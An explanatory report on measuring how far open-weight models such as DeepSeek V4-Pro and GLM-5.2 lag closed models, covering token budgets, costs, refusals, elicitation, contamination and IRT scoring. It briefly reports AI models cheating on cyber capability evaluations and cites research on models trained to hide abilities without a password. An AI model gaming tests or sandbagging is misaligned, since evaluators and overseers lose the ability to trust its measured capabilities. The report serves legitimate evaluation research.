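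Still, the test supports the suspicion that longer evaluations may understate what a model can do. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated network attack, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep a long plan going. A scaffold that keeps track of the plan would help with the second problem. If that was what stopped GLM-5.2, a skilled group with its own scaffold could get further than AISI's result suggests.

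Scaffolds can also inflate scores, because a model with access to a computer may pass the test without doing the task. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read records of what the model did before they trust an unexpectedly good score.

### What counts towards the limit

A model that works through a task in many steps re-reads the whole record at each step, so it can read an enormous number of tokens even when it writes few. Re-reading takes little computation because the server can store its earlier calculations and reuse them, which is called caching. Counting every token equally would therefore greatly overstate the computation a long task uses.

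CAISI's budgets use weighted tokens instead. Each token the model writes counts in full. Unique input, meaning text the model reads for the first time, counts at 23%, and total input, including everything it re-reads, counts at 2%:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens during a task and reads 500,000 tokens of distinct text. Because it re-reads the record many times, its total input is 20 million tokens. The weighted total is 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench, its private software benchmark, and on its hacking puzzles, so this attempt would be within the limit. On SWE-Bench Verified the limit was 500,000, so CAISI would have stopped the model before it finished.

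AISI's limits look far higher. It allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and 100 million per attempt on its simulated networks. AISI mentions no weighting, so its figures are not directly comparable with CAISI's. But CAISI's formula counts every token as at least 0.02 weighted tokens, so 100 million tokens would come to at least 2 million weighted tokens, twice CAISI's largest budget.

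In blog posts from 2026, UK AISI reported that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the frontier seems to advance. It also concluded from work with the security company Irregular that recent models need large token budgets in cyber tests.

A low token limit affects the measured lag only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, the two open-weight models matched the same closed models as before. This is good evidence that the lower limit did not distort those two comparisons.

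Kimi K3 might be more sensitive to a tight token limit. Moonshot published scores for K3 at maximum effort, and thezvi thought K3 typically used many more tokens at that setting than Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol did in similar tests. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer will lose more points under a tight limit, even if its tokens are cheaper.

### Equal tokens or equal money

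Giving every model the same number of tokens is a fair way to compare how efficiently they think. But someone who wants a piece of work done, lawful or not, is more likely to have a budget in dollars, and a dollar buys far more tokens from some models than from others. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices:

| What the money buys | Open-weight model | Closed model | Closed price ÷ open price |
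|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network | GLM-5.2: $46 | Claude Opus 4.6: $85 | 1.8 |
| One 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | Claude Opus 4.5: $85 | 71 |
| One short task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | 2.5 |
| One short task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | 45 |

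A user could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each V4-Pro attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^71, or about 97%. An evaluator who compared one attempt by each model would miss this benefit of repeated attempts.

Extra attempts don't help if the model can't do one of the steps at all. A real target may also notice repeated attacks, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The 71 attempts are therefore less likely to succeed against a well-defended company than the calculation suggests.

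Equal money would help GLM-5.2 much less. At AISI's prices, $85 buys fewer than two attempts, so matching budgets by money instead of tokens hardly affects the comparison with Opus 4.6. Chinese open-weight models vary too much in price for a lag estimate to treat them all as cheap. The price difference is largest for DeepSeek, whose V4-Flash model cost less than a hundredth as much to run on benchmarks as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the research firm Artificial Analysis (reported in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models*).

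AISI had found DeepSeek V4-Pro about 45 times cheaper than its closed counterpart, but CAISI found a much smaller cost advantage when it compared the model with GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Most of that disagreement comes from which model CAISI compared with V4-Pro. CAISI began with US models and removed those that did significantly worse than V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The obvious objection is that a test of whether DeepSeek is cheap shouldn't begin by excluding most of the expensive alternatives. CAISI had concluded that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, but it did not report what GPT-5 would have cost.

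The choice is easier to defend as advice to a buyer. Someone who needs a model of about V4-Pro's ability has no reason to pay for Opus 4.5 if a cheaper American model will do, so GPT-5.4 mini is the relevant competitor. But GPT-5.4 mini was slightly weaker than V4-Pro, which equalled or beat it on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI had scores for both. CAISI also left PortBench out of the cost comparison because its scoring didn't suit the method, and left out a test of abstract reasoning because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

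The result also depends on the kind of work the model does. At the prices CAISI used, DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75), but less for output and about a fifth as much for cached input. The attempt in the weighted-token example would cost about $2.20 with V4-Pro and $3.19 with GPT-5.4 mini if the server cached everything it could. A task with a lot of new input and little output could cost more with DeepSeek.

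A useful report would show how well each model does with the same token budget and with the same amount of money. Equal-token tests are better for estimating how far a developer's research has advanced, while equal-money tests are better for estimating how soon a capability will become affordable to people who could misuse it.

### Refusals on both sides

Refusals can also make a test understate a model's ability, so CAISI tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards off. GLM-5.2 had none either, since it ran on CAISI's servers and CAISI didn't add any.

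The public versions of the closed models have their filters on, so an ordinary user may get much less help with hacking from them than from the tested versions. Anyone with the hardware can get close to GLM-5.2's tested performance, so the measured gap is longer than the gap between the versions an attacker can use without special permission.

CAISI left trained refusals active in all the models, which can bias the estimated gap in either direction. If an open-weight model refuses a task, the gap looks too long, because people who have the weights can remove that behaviour. Refusals by a closed model make the gap in ability look too short, because the model may have been able to do the task.

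So far, refusals seem to have had little effect on the open-weight models' results in cyber tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten long exploit-development tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but a few repeat attempts were enough to get results.

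The wording of a test affects how well it measures a model's ability. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests but none of the exploit-development tasks, which were not framed as malicious. A test that described its tasks as crimes would therefore have measured the model's willingness more than its ability.

Refusals could matter more in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the models answered, but didn't check whether the answers were right. To estimate how far a model lags in biological knowledge, an evaluator would first have to separate the questions it refuses from those it lacks the knowledge to answer.

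### How hard to push

Evaluators can raise a score further with more effort. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, lists several ways to do this: prompts that encourage planning, extra tools, choosing the best of several answers, better scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. It mentions research that found gains comparable to those from using 5 to 20 times as much computing power in training.

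The protocol is a checklist for AISI's own researchers. Before trying to improve a score, they establish a baseline and run a pilot study. They look for obvious failures, such as a model that isn't using its tools properly, and report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. They also have to use separate tasks to develop a technique and to measure it. Otherwise they could keep adjusting a prompt until it suited the test tasks, and the score would be too high.

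UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. A novice may type a simple request, while an expert group can build a scaffold, judge the answers and pay for many attempts. A single score can't describe both, so evaluators would make a security estimate more useful by reporting what a model achieved with a given amount of skill and money.

AISI made no such effort for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. It judges that it probably underestimated them slightly, but it did not run the fuller tests that would show by how much. The judgement is believable because the models already had tools, several attempts and large token budgets, which provide some of the benefits on the list. Better elicitation would also raise the closed models' scores, so the lag would shrink only if the open-weight models gained more.

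Open-weight models have one clear advantage for evaluators, because anyone with the weights can train them further. This fine-tuning uses far less computing power than training a model from the beginning. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared it with other elicitation methods on models trained to hide their abilities unless they received a password. Fine-tuning worked best at bringing out those abilities without the password. Models trained to hide a skill are unusual, but the experiment shows that prompts alone can miss a large part of a model's ability.

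OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the risk of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, then compared them with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

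The study is reassuring about gpt-oss, although OpenAI was judging its own product and had a reason to want to release it. It included a version of the model that the evaluators had trained further for the tests, but the government assessments, AISI's comparison and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, did not. OpenAI's result can't substitute for testing other models this way, because another model might gain more from the same training.

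This omission will matter more if developers start removing dangerous abilities before release. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

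If the figures are right, a standard test of K3.1 Pro would underestimate Moonshot's ability to build a strong cyber model, and possibly also what others could make from the weights. UK AISI studied a similar precaution in open-weight protein models and found that filtering the training data was effective but might not survive fine-tuning. That result may not carry over to hacking, which is a very different subject. An evaluator could find out by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro in a secure setting and measuring how much of the missing 9.5 points it regains.

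## Choosing tests the developer has not trained for

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, the model's scores in the company's own evaluation were about level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested the model and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen the benchmarks for its own evaluation, while CAISI's suite included tests with unpublished questions. The two estimates differ by six months, which is as long as the entire lag CAISI later measured for GLM-5.2.

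### How public tests inflate scores

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train on text from much of the web, and a public benchmark's questions and answers spread to code repositories, forums and research papers. A developer can filter out exact copies but will probably miss some paraphrases and translations. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

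A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. If staff check the same popular test after every change, they will tend to keep the changes that raise the score. They may also collect practice tasks that resemble the test. The model gets better at that kind of task but may improve much less at work that nobody measures.

Selective reporting inflates a developer's standing even if its model was not trained on the test questions. Suppose two equally capable models each win 10 of 20 benchmarks. If one developer publishes only its model's 10 wins, that model will seem to be ahead.

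A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the mathematics test AIME 2025 from its index. GPT-5.2 had scored 96.88% on it, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On OTIS-AIME 2025, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 100% and V4-Pro at 97%, a difference of about one problem in 30. GPT-5.5 might be far better at mathematics, but the test has no harder problems that could reveal the difference.

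All of this helps closed models too, so the lag looks shorter than it is only if open-weight models gain more. That is plausible, because a developer with fewer resources has fewer customers to vouch for its model and relies more on published scores to attract attention.

### The tests in CAISI's suite

CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It described two of them, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated.

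CAISI built PortBench and keeps its tasks private. In each task, the model receives a working command-line tool, a program that people run by typing commands, and must rewrite it in another programming language, such as from Python to Rust. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes.

ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. CAISI used the semi-private set, whose tasks a limited number of outside parties may have seen. Unlike the foundation, CAISI averaged scores across tasks, so its figures are not comparable with the official ones.

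CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI chose difficult puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University and used the benchmark to test both V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Its later report on GLM-5.2 calls the benchmark public. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated the full score statistically.

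CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This rules out dropping a test because a Chinese model did well on it. It doesn't show that the suite was balanced to begin with, since CAISI had tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025 and had some idea of their weaknesses. The suite also changes, and by July CAISI's results no longer included ARC-AGI-2 but did include ExploitBench. A dated public list of tests, with reasons for each change, would make the commitment easier to check.

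CAISI's chart contrasting its results with DeepSeek's is also selective. One half shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, and the other shows only tests on which V4-Pro trailed the US models. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, which the chart omits. The eight-month estimate is based on the full suite, so the chart doesn't bias it, but a reader who saw only the chart would think V4-Pro was weaker than CAISI found.

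### Secrecy, difficulty or long tasks

Percentages can hide large differences near the top of a scale, so it helps to compare odds, meaning successes divided by failures. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, which gives odds of 78/22, or about 3.5. V4-Pro scored 44%, which gives odds of 44/56, or about 0.79. GPT-5.5's odds are about 4.5 times V4-Pro's.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from CAISI's rounded scores and are only rough, especially for PortBench, where the score is the share of test cases passed.

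| Benchmark | Kind of test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | Odds, GPT-5.5 ÷ V4-Pro | Odds, Opus 4.6 ÷ V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Private, many steps | 78% | 60% | 44% | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private, puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public, many steps | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public, many steps | 81% | 79% | 74% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
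| FrontierScience | Public, short answers | 79% | 72% | 74% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public, multiple choice | 96% | 91% | 90% | 2.7 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek's claim that V4-Pro is level with Opus 4.6 is true on the two public science tests and nearly true on SWE-Bench Verified. On the other three tests, Opus 4.6 had about twice V4-Pro's odds of success.

Secrecy can't fully explain this pattern, because the largest gap with GPT-5.5 is on the public hacking puzzles. V4-Pro's 32% score there is an estimate, but it would have to be about 62% to bring the ratio between the two models' scores down to that on SWE-Bench Verified. The need to work in many steps doesn't explain the pattern either, because the gap is small on SWE-Bench Verified, which also requires long work with tools, and large on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of self-contained puzzles.

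Difficulty is harder to rule out. GPT-5.5 scored between 78% and 81% on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, so they were about equally hard for it, whereas V4-Pro's scores ranged from 44% to 74%. But a test can stop separating models at scores well below 100%, for instance if some of its questions are faulty. In CAISI's results, every model from GPT-5.4 mini to Mythos Preview scored between 72% and 83% on FrontierScience. GPQA-Diamond has the opposite problem. The gap there is only six points, but V4-Pro made more than twice as many mistakes as GPT-5.5.

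DeepSeek's report doesn't feature the three tests with the largest gaps. DeepSeek had no access to PortBench, so leaving it out was not cherry-picking. Still, tuning would produce this pattern. A developer has a reason to track its score on SWE-Bench Verified, which customers recognise, and much less reason to track its score on a set of hacking puzzles that a US agency assembled.

GPT-5.4 mini's scores weaken that explanation. OpenAI's small model scored 41% on PortBench, 32% on the hacking puzzles, 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 74% on FrontierScience, a profile almost the same as V4-Pro's. If DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests much more than OpenAI did, V4-Pro should match GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Verified and fall behind it on PortBench. Instead, it did slightly better on both. Either OpenAI tuned its small model just as heavily, or models below the frontier tend to do badly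 on tests like PortBench whoever makes them. CAISI's results show that DeepSeek's selection of tests made V4-Pro look closer to the frontier than it was, but they are weak evidence of contamination.

### Z.ai's claim about coding

Z.ai claimed that the coding ability of GLM-5.2 was "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar numbers of tokens. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (±4.5 points) and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% (±4.0 points), a gap too large for the margins of error to explain. Even the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the V4-Pro evaluation. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but judged it significantly less capable than Opus 4.6 on this test.

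CAISI's results on a public test, SWE-Bench Verified, also count against Z.ai's claim. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, compared with 87.1% for Opus 4.8 and 79% for Opus 4.6. The odds of success for Opus 4.8 were about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, which gives no sign that public questions helped GLM-5.2 more than they helped Opus 4.8. Z.ai may have used a different scaffold or token budget, which could explain part of the difference between its claim and CAISI's results.

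The two coding tests also rank the American models in opposite orders. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on the private PortBench. Between versions 4.6 and 4.8, Opus gained eight points on the public test and almost nothing on the private one. If a high public score and a lower private score proved contamination, they would implicate Anthropic as much as Z.ai. The tests may also measure different skills, since SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing existing software and PortBench involves rewriting a program in a new language. PortBench is good evidence against a broad claim of parity in coding, but it can't measure coding ability as a whole because it tests only one kind of job.

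### The same gap on more benchmarks

*How far behind are open models*, a blog post by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, also found that open-weight models lag further behind closed models on private tests. It measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score level on 17 benchmarks after closed models first reached it. The lag was roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months on the nine public ones.

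Some of that difference probably isn't due to secrecy. Scores on four of the public benchmarks came largely from developers or others who submitted results, often using different set-ups, while a single organisation ran all the tests on each private benchmark. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of private questions with the effect of independent testing. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are also private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject.

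Two problems may make open-weight models' lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Testers who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through outside hosts, which may lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and ARC's semi-private puzzles had passed through the closed developers' servers. Any help from this would have gone to closed models. The real effect of secrecy is therefore probably smaller than the blog post's figures suggest.

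The paper nonetheless speculates that the lag in real work may be even longer than the lag on private tests, because large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and may concentrate less on benchmark scores. If so, open-weight models have a real weakness that public benchmarks fail to detect, even if nobody has cheated.

### A commercial index moves to private tests

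Artificial Analysis has gradually moved its combined index of model capability towards private material. In September 2026, it raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, partly "to prevent gaming". It released version 5 of the index in October. Five of the nine tests on its methodology page have private material, and those five make up 60% of the total weight.

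IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading closed one then grew from 3 points to 12, and attributes the comparison to Artificial Analysis. The figures for individual tests support CAISI's findings less clearly than this overall gap appears to, though Artificial Analysis is a private company with no national interest in the result.

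The largest gaps that IT之家 reports are on two public tests. On HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks done on a computer, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. Opus 5.5 scored no higher than Astra on the second test, so at the index's weights the two tests account for at most 7.5 of the 12 points between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5.

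Open-weight models did fairly well on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test in which models make changes to real open-source software. The changes are graded on whether the software's maintainers would accept them, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and K3.1 Pro 25.5%, close to the 25.7% of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Opus 5.5 scored highest.

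Version 5 also gave more weight to long practical tasks and added several new tests. A new public test works somewhat like a private one for its first few months, because developers have had little time to train for it. This may explain the large gap on Terminal-Bench-Science. It is less likely to explain the gap on HLE-Diamond, because that test is a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, an older public benchmark.

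Another problem is that the reported gap counts K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet released, as an open-weight model. The best models with downloadable weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32 points. They trailed Opus 5.5 by 26 points, more than twice the reported gap.

Comparing the same models across versions of the index avoids this problem. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Fable 5 60. By September the firm had added private tests worth a fifth of the index, and the three scored 44, 47 and 50. K3 had fallen one point further behind Sol and three points further behind Fable 5. All three models lost at least ten points, so most of K3's drop had nothing to do with its open weights.

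An earlier version of the index also helps explain the dispute over V4-Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI* used it to find the first closed model with a similar score and put V4-Pro 2.2 months behind. DeepSeek's own figures had implied almost the same gap. Since the scores came from Artificial Analysis rather than DeepSeek, an outsider could honestly reach the two-month estimate with a different set of tests.

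### Objections to secret tests

Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and companies, worked with CAISSI on a held-out chemistry benchmark of 600 questions. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The argument is sound, although Scale has a commercial interest in making it. The best models answered only about 67% of the questions correctly, so the test can also measure further progress.

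The drawback of a secret test is that outsiders can't check it. DeepSeek, for example, can't look through PortBench for faulty test cases or for tasks that suit one model's habits better than another's. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish a fuller description of PortBench, but a description would not expose mistakes in the hidden cases. Artificial Analysis publishes a small sample dataset for one of its private tests, which at least lets people judge the style of the tasks. CAISI could do the same and release old tasks once it has replaced them.

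CAISI writes PortBench and belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. Committing to a suite in advance doesn't remove that conflict of interest, because CAISI chose the suite. The best available evidence against bias is that the odds ratio between GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro is almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI didn't write, as on PortBench. CAISI has also published results that weaken claims of American dominance, such as GLM-5.2's short lag in cyber security. Both make it less likely that CAISI rigged PortBench, though its choice of tasks could still be biased in subtler ways. AISI could test for that bias by running PortBench itself, or by writing a similar private test without CAISI's help.

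A private test can favour some models even when a company runs it. Artificial Analysis grades part of AA-Briefcase, its private test of office work, by having other models choose the better of two answers. It uses three judges from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to limit any preference for a judge's own family, but no judge comes from the same family as a Chinese open-weight model.

Secret tests also become less secret with use. DeepSeek and Z.ai never receive CAISI's questions, because CAISI runs their models itself. But it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it sends PortBench tasks to outside servers each time. There is no evidence that either company has trained on these tasks. If either did, the measured lag would be too long, and CAISI would need new tasks to detect the error.

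### Telling contamination from weakness

A low score on a private test may mean that a model memorised the public tests or that it is bad at the new work. To find out which, the evaluator can write new variants of the public questions, matched in kind and difficulty, and run the same models on both sets with the same scaffold and budget.

On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. Suppose V4-Pro fell to 60% on a fresh set of questions while GPT-5.5 fell only to 79%. Familiarity with the original questions would then probably explain V4-Pro's 74%. If both fell by two points, V4-Pro's public score would be sound, and its poor result on PortBench would point to a real weakness at that kind of work. The comparison must include the drop for closed models because the new questions may be harder.

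Revelo, which runs a commercial leaderboard, has tried part of this with new tasks modelled on public coding benchmarks, described in *Code Index is live!* DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 38.9 on the index, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.4 and well behind Claude Opus 5 at 48.3. Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. The Chinese models clearly didn't collapse on unfamiliar tasks. But Revelo used different scaffolds for different models, and measuring contamination would also require the models' scores on the original benchmarks under the same conditions.

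With open weights, an evaluator can check more directly whether a model has trained on a public benchmark, by comparing the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of each question with the probability it assigns to a paraphrase. If the original wording is consistently much more probable across the benchmark, the model has probably trained on that benchmark. This check can't detect tuning on similar tasks, so an evaluator would still need fresh questions to detect that.

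These checks would be especially useful for very small developers. A ten-person company would usually start from someone else's open-weight model and inherit any contamination in it. Its public scores could be high even if the company had not improved the model. Running fresh tasks on both the original model and the company's version would show how much of the model's ability came from the company's own work.

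## Turning test scores into months behind the frontier

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro produced nine percentages, from 32% on hacking puzzles to 97% on a mathematics test, and a headline estimate that the model is about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI makes that estimate by combining each model's results into a single ability score, then finding when American models reached the same score as V4-Pro. Both steps involve choices that can change the estimate by months, even if no developer has trained on the test questions.

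### One score for each model

CAISI compares models using item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here, the test-takers are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Averaging the percentages would be simpler, but models aren't all given the same tests, and ten points on an easy test don't mean the same as ten points on a hard one.

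CAISI chose the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that an AI model succeeds at a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference between θ and δ into a probability. A model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It succeeds 88% of the time if θ is 2 units above δ, and 12% if θ is 2 units below.

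Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them from a large table of which models solved which tasks, using the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. A model gets a high θ if it solves tasks that most others fail, and a task gets a high δ if only strong models solve it.

The formula is easier to use when written as odds. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. Under this formula, a model with three times another's odds on one task has three times its odds on every task.

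CAISI reports θ on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds of success by ten and a 200-point difference multiplies them by about three. One unit of θ is about 174 points. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful.

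### Weights and missing results

If every problem counted equally, the largest benchmarks would dominate the fit. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems, while OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30. For the V4-Pro evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

Of the nine benchmarks V4-Pro was tested on, one covered cyber security and one covered abstract reasoning, so each of those got 20% of the weight. Each of the two software and two science benchmarks got 10%, and each of the three mathematics benchmarks got just under 7%. One OTIS-AIME problem therefore counted about 11 times as much as one SWE-Bench problem. These shares are approximate because the full fit covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and CAISI doesn't explain how the weights work for a model that wasn't tested on every benchmark.

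The table often has gaps because evaluators rarely run old models on new benchmarks, or new models on benchmarks that have become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab calls such results "missing-by-design" and points out that the pattern of gaps is informative, since newer models tend to be more capable. IRT can place models on one scale despite the gaps, provided enough models were run on both old and new benchmarks to link them.

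CAISI had run V4-Pro on only some of the 285 hacking puzzles, so it also used IRT to estimate the model's score on the full set. Other models' results show how difficult the remaining puzzles are. For example, if V4-Pro's ability were 0 and three of the remaining puzzles had difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, the formula would give it a 73%, 50% and 12% chance of solving them, so its expected score on the three would be 45%. The blog post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* suggests that such predictions can work well. It used 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and predicted performance from only 1–3% of the questions.

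But the prediction depends on which puzzles were sampled. IRT corrects for a sample that is unusually easy or hard, but not for one that favours a particular kind of hacking. CAISI doesn't report how it selected the puzzles or how many V4-Pro attempted, and this benchmark has a fifth of the weight.

### V4-Pro's score

The fit put V4-Pro at 800 points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±28. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

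| Model | Score | Gap to V4-Pro | Odds of success compared with V4-Pro | Success on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | +460 | 14 times | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | +199 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 | 0.75 times | 43% |

For GPT-5.5, the calculation is 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. Odds of 14 to 1 are a success rate of 14/15, or about 93%. On a harder task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time.

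Total scores on individual benchmarks hide much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro, because each benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail. On PortBench, for instance, the odds calculated from GPT-5.5's total score are only about 4.5 times V4-Pro's, rather than fourteen times.

Suppose V4-Pro solves 97% of 40 easy tasks, half of 20 medium ones and 3% of 40 hard ones, for a total of 50 out of 100. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times the odds of solving each task, it would solve nearly all the easy tasks, 93% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones, for a total of about 71. Calculated from these totals, GPT-5.5's odds would be 71/29 and V4-Pro's 50/50, a ratio of only about 2.4.

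### From points to months

CAISI found that V4-Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, about 8.5 months later. If GPT-5 also stands near 800 points, the American frontier gained 460 points in that time:

460 points ÷ 8.5 months ≈ 54 points a month

At that pace, V4-Pro's margin of error of ±28 points equals about half a month. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin for the gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 is about ±40 points, or about three-quarters of a month. These conversions are calculated from published scores and dates, and CAISI doesn't make them.

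The half-month margin greatly understates the uncertainty in the lag. CAISI gives no numerical score for GPT-5, and if that score were 850 instead of 800, V4-Pro would be about a month further behind. The margin also doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, any errors in how CAISI ran the model, or the assumption that the frontier advances at a steady pace.

The pace of progress can be uneven. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, scored 999, while a straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 gives about 1,124 points for that date. Progress averaged about 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and about 103 from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. V4-Pro's ±28 points could therefore correspond to anything from about a week to almost a month.

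### Different ways to define the lag

AISI matches an open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance and counts the months between their releases. This method is easy to explain and doesn't assume anything about how fast the frontier moves. But the evaluator has to compare only against models that were at the frontier when they came out. In CAISI's table, the model closest to V4-Pro is GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026. Matching V4-Pro to it would give a lag of about one month, even though OpenAI already had much stronger models by then.

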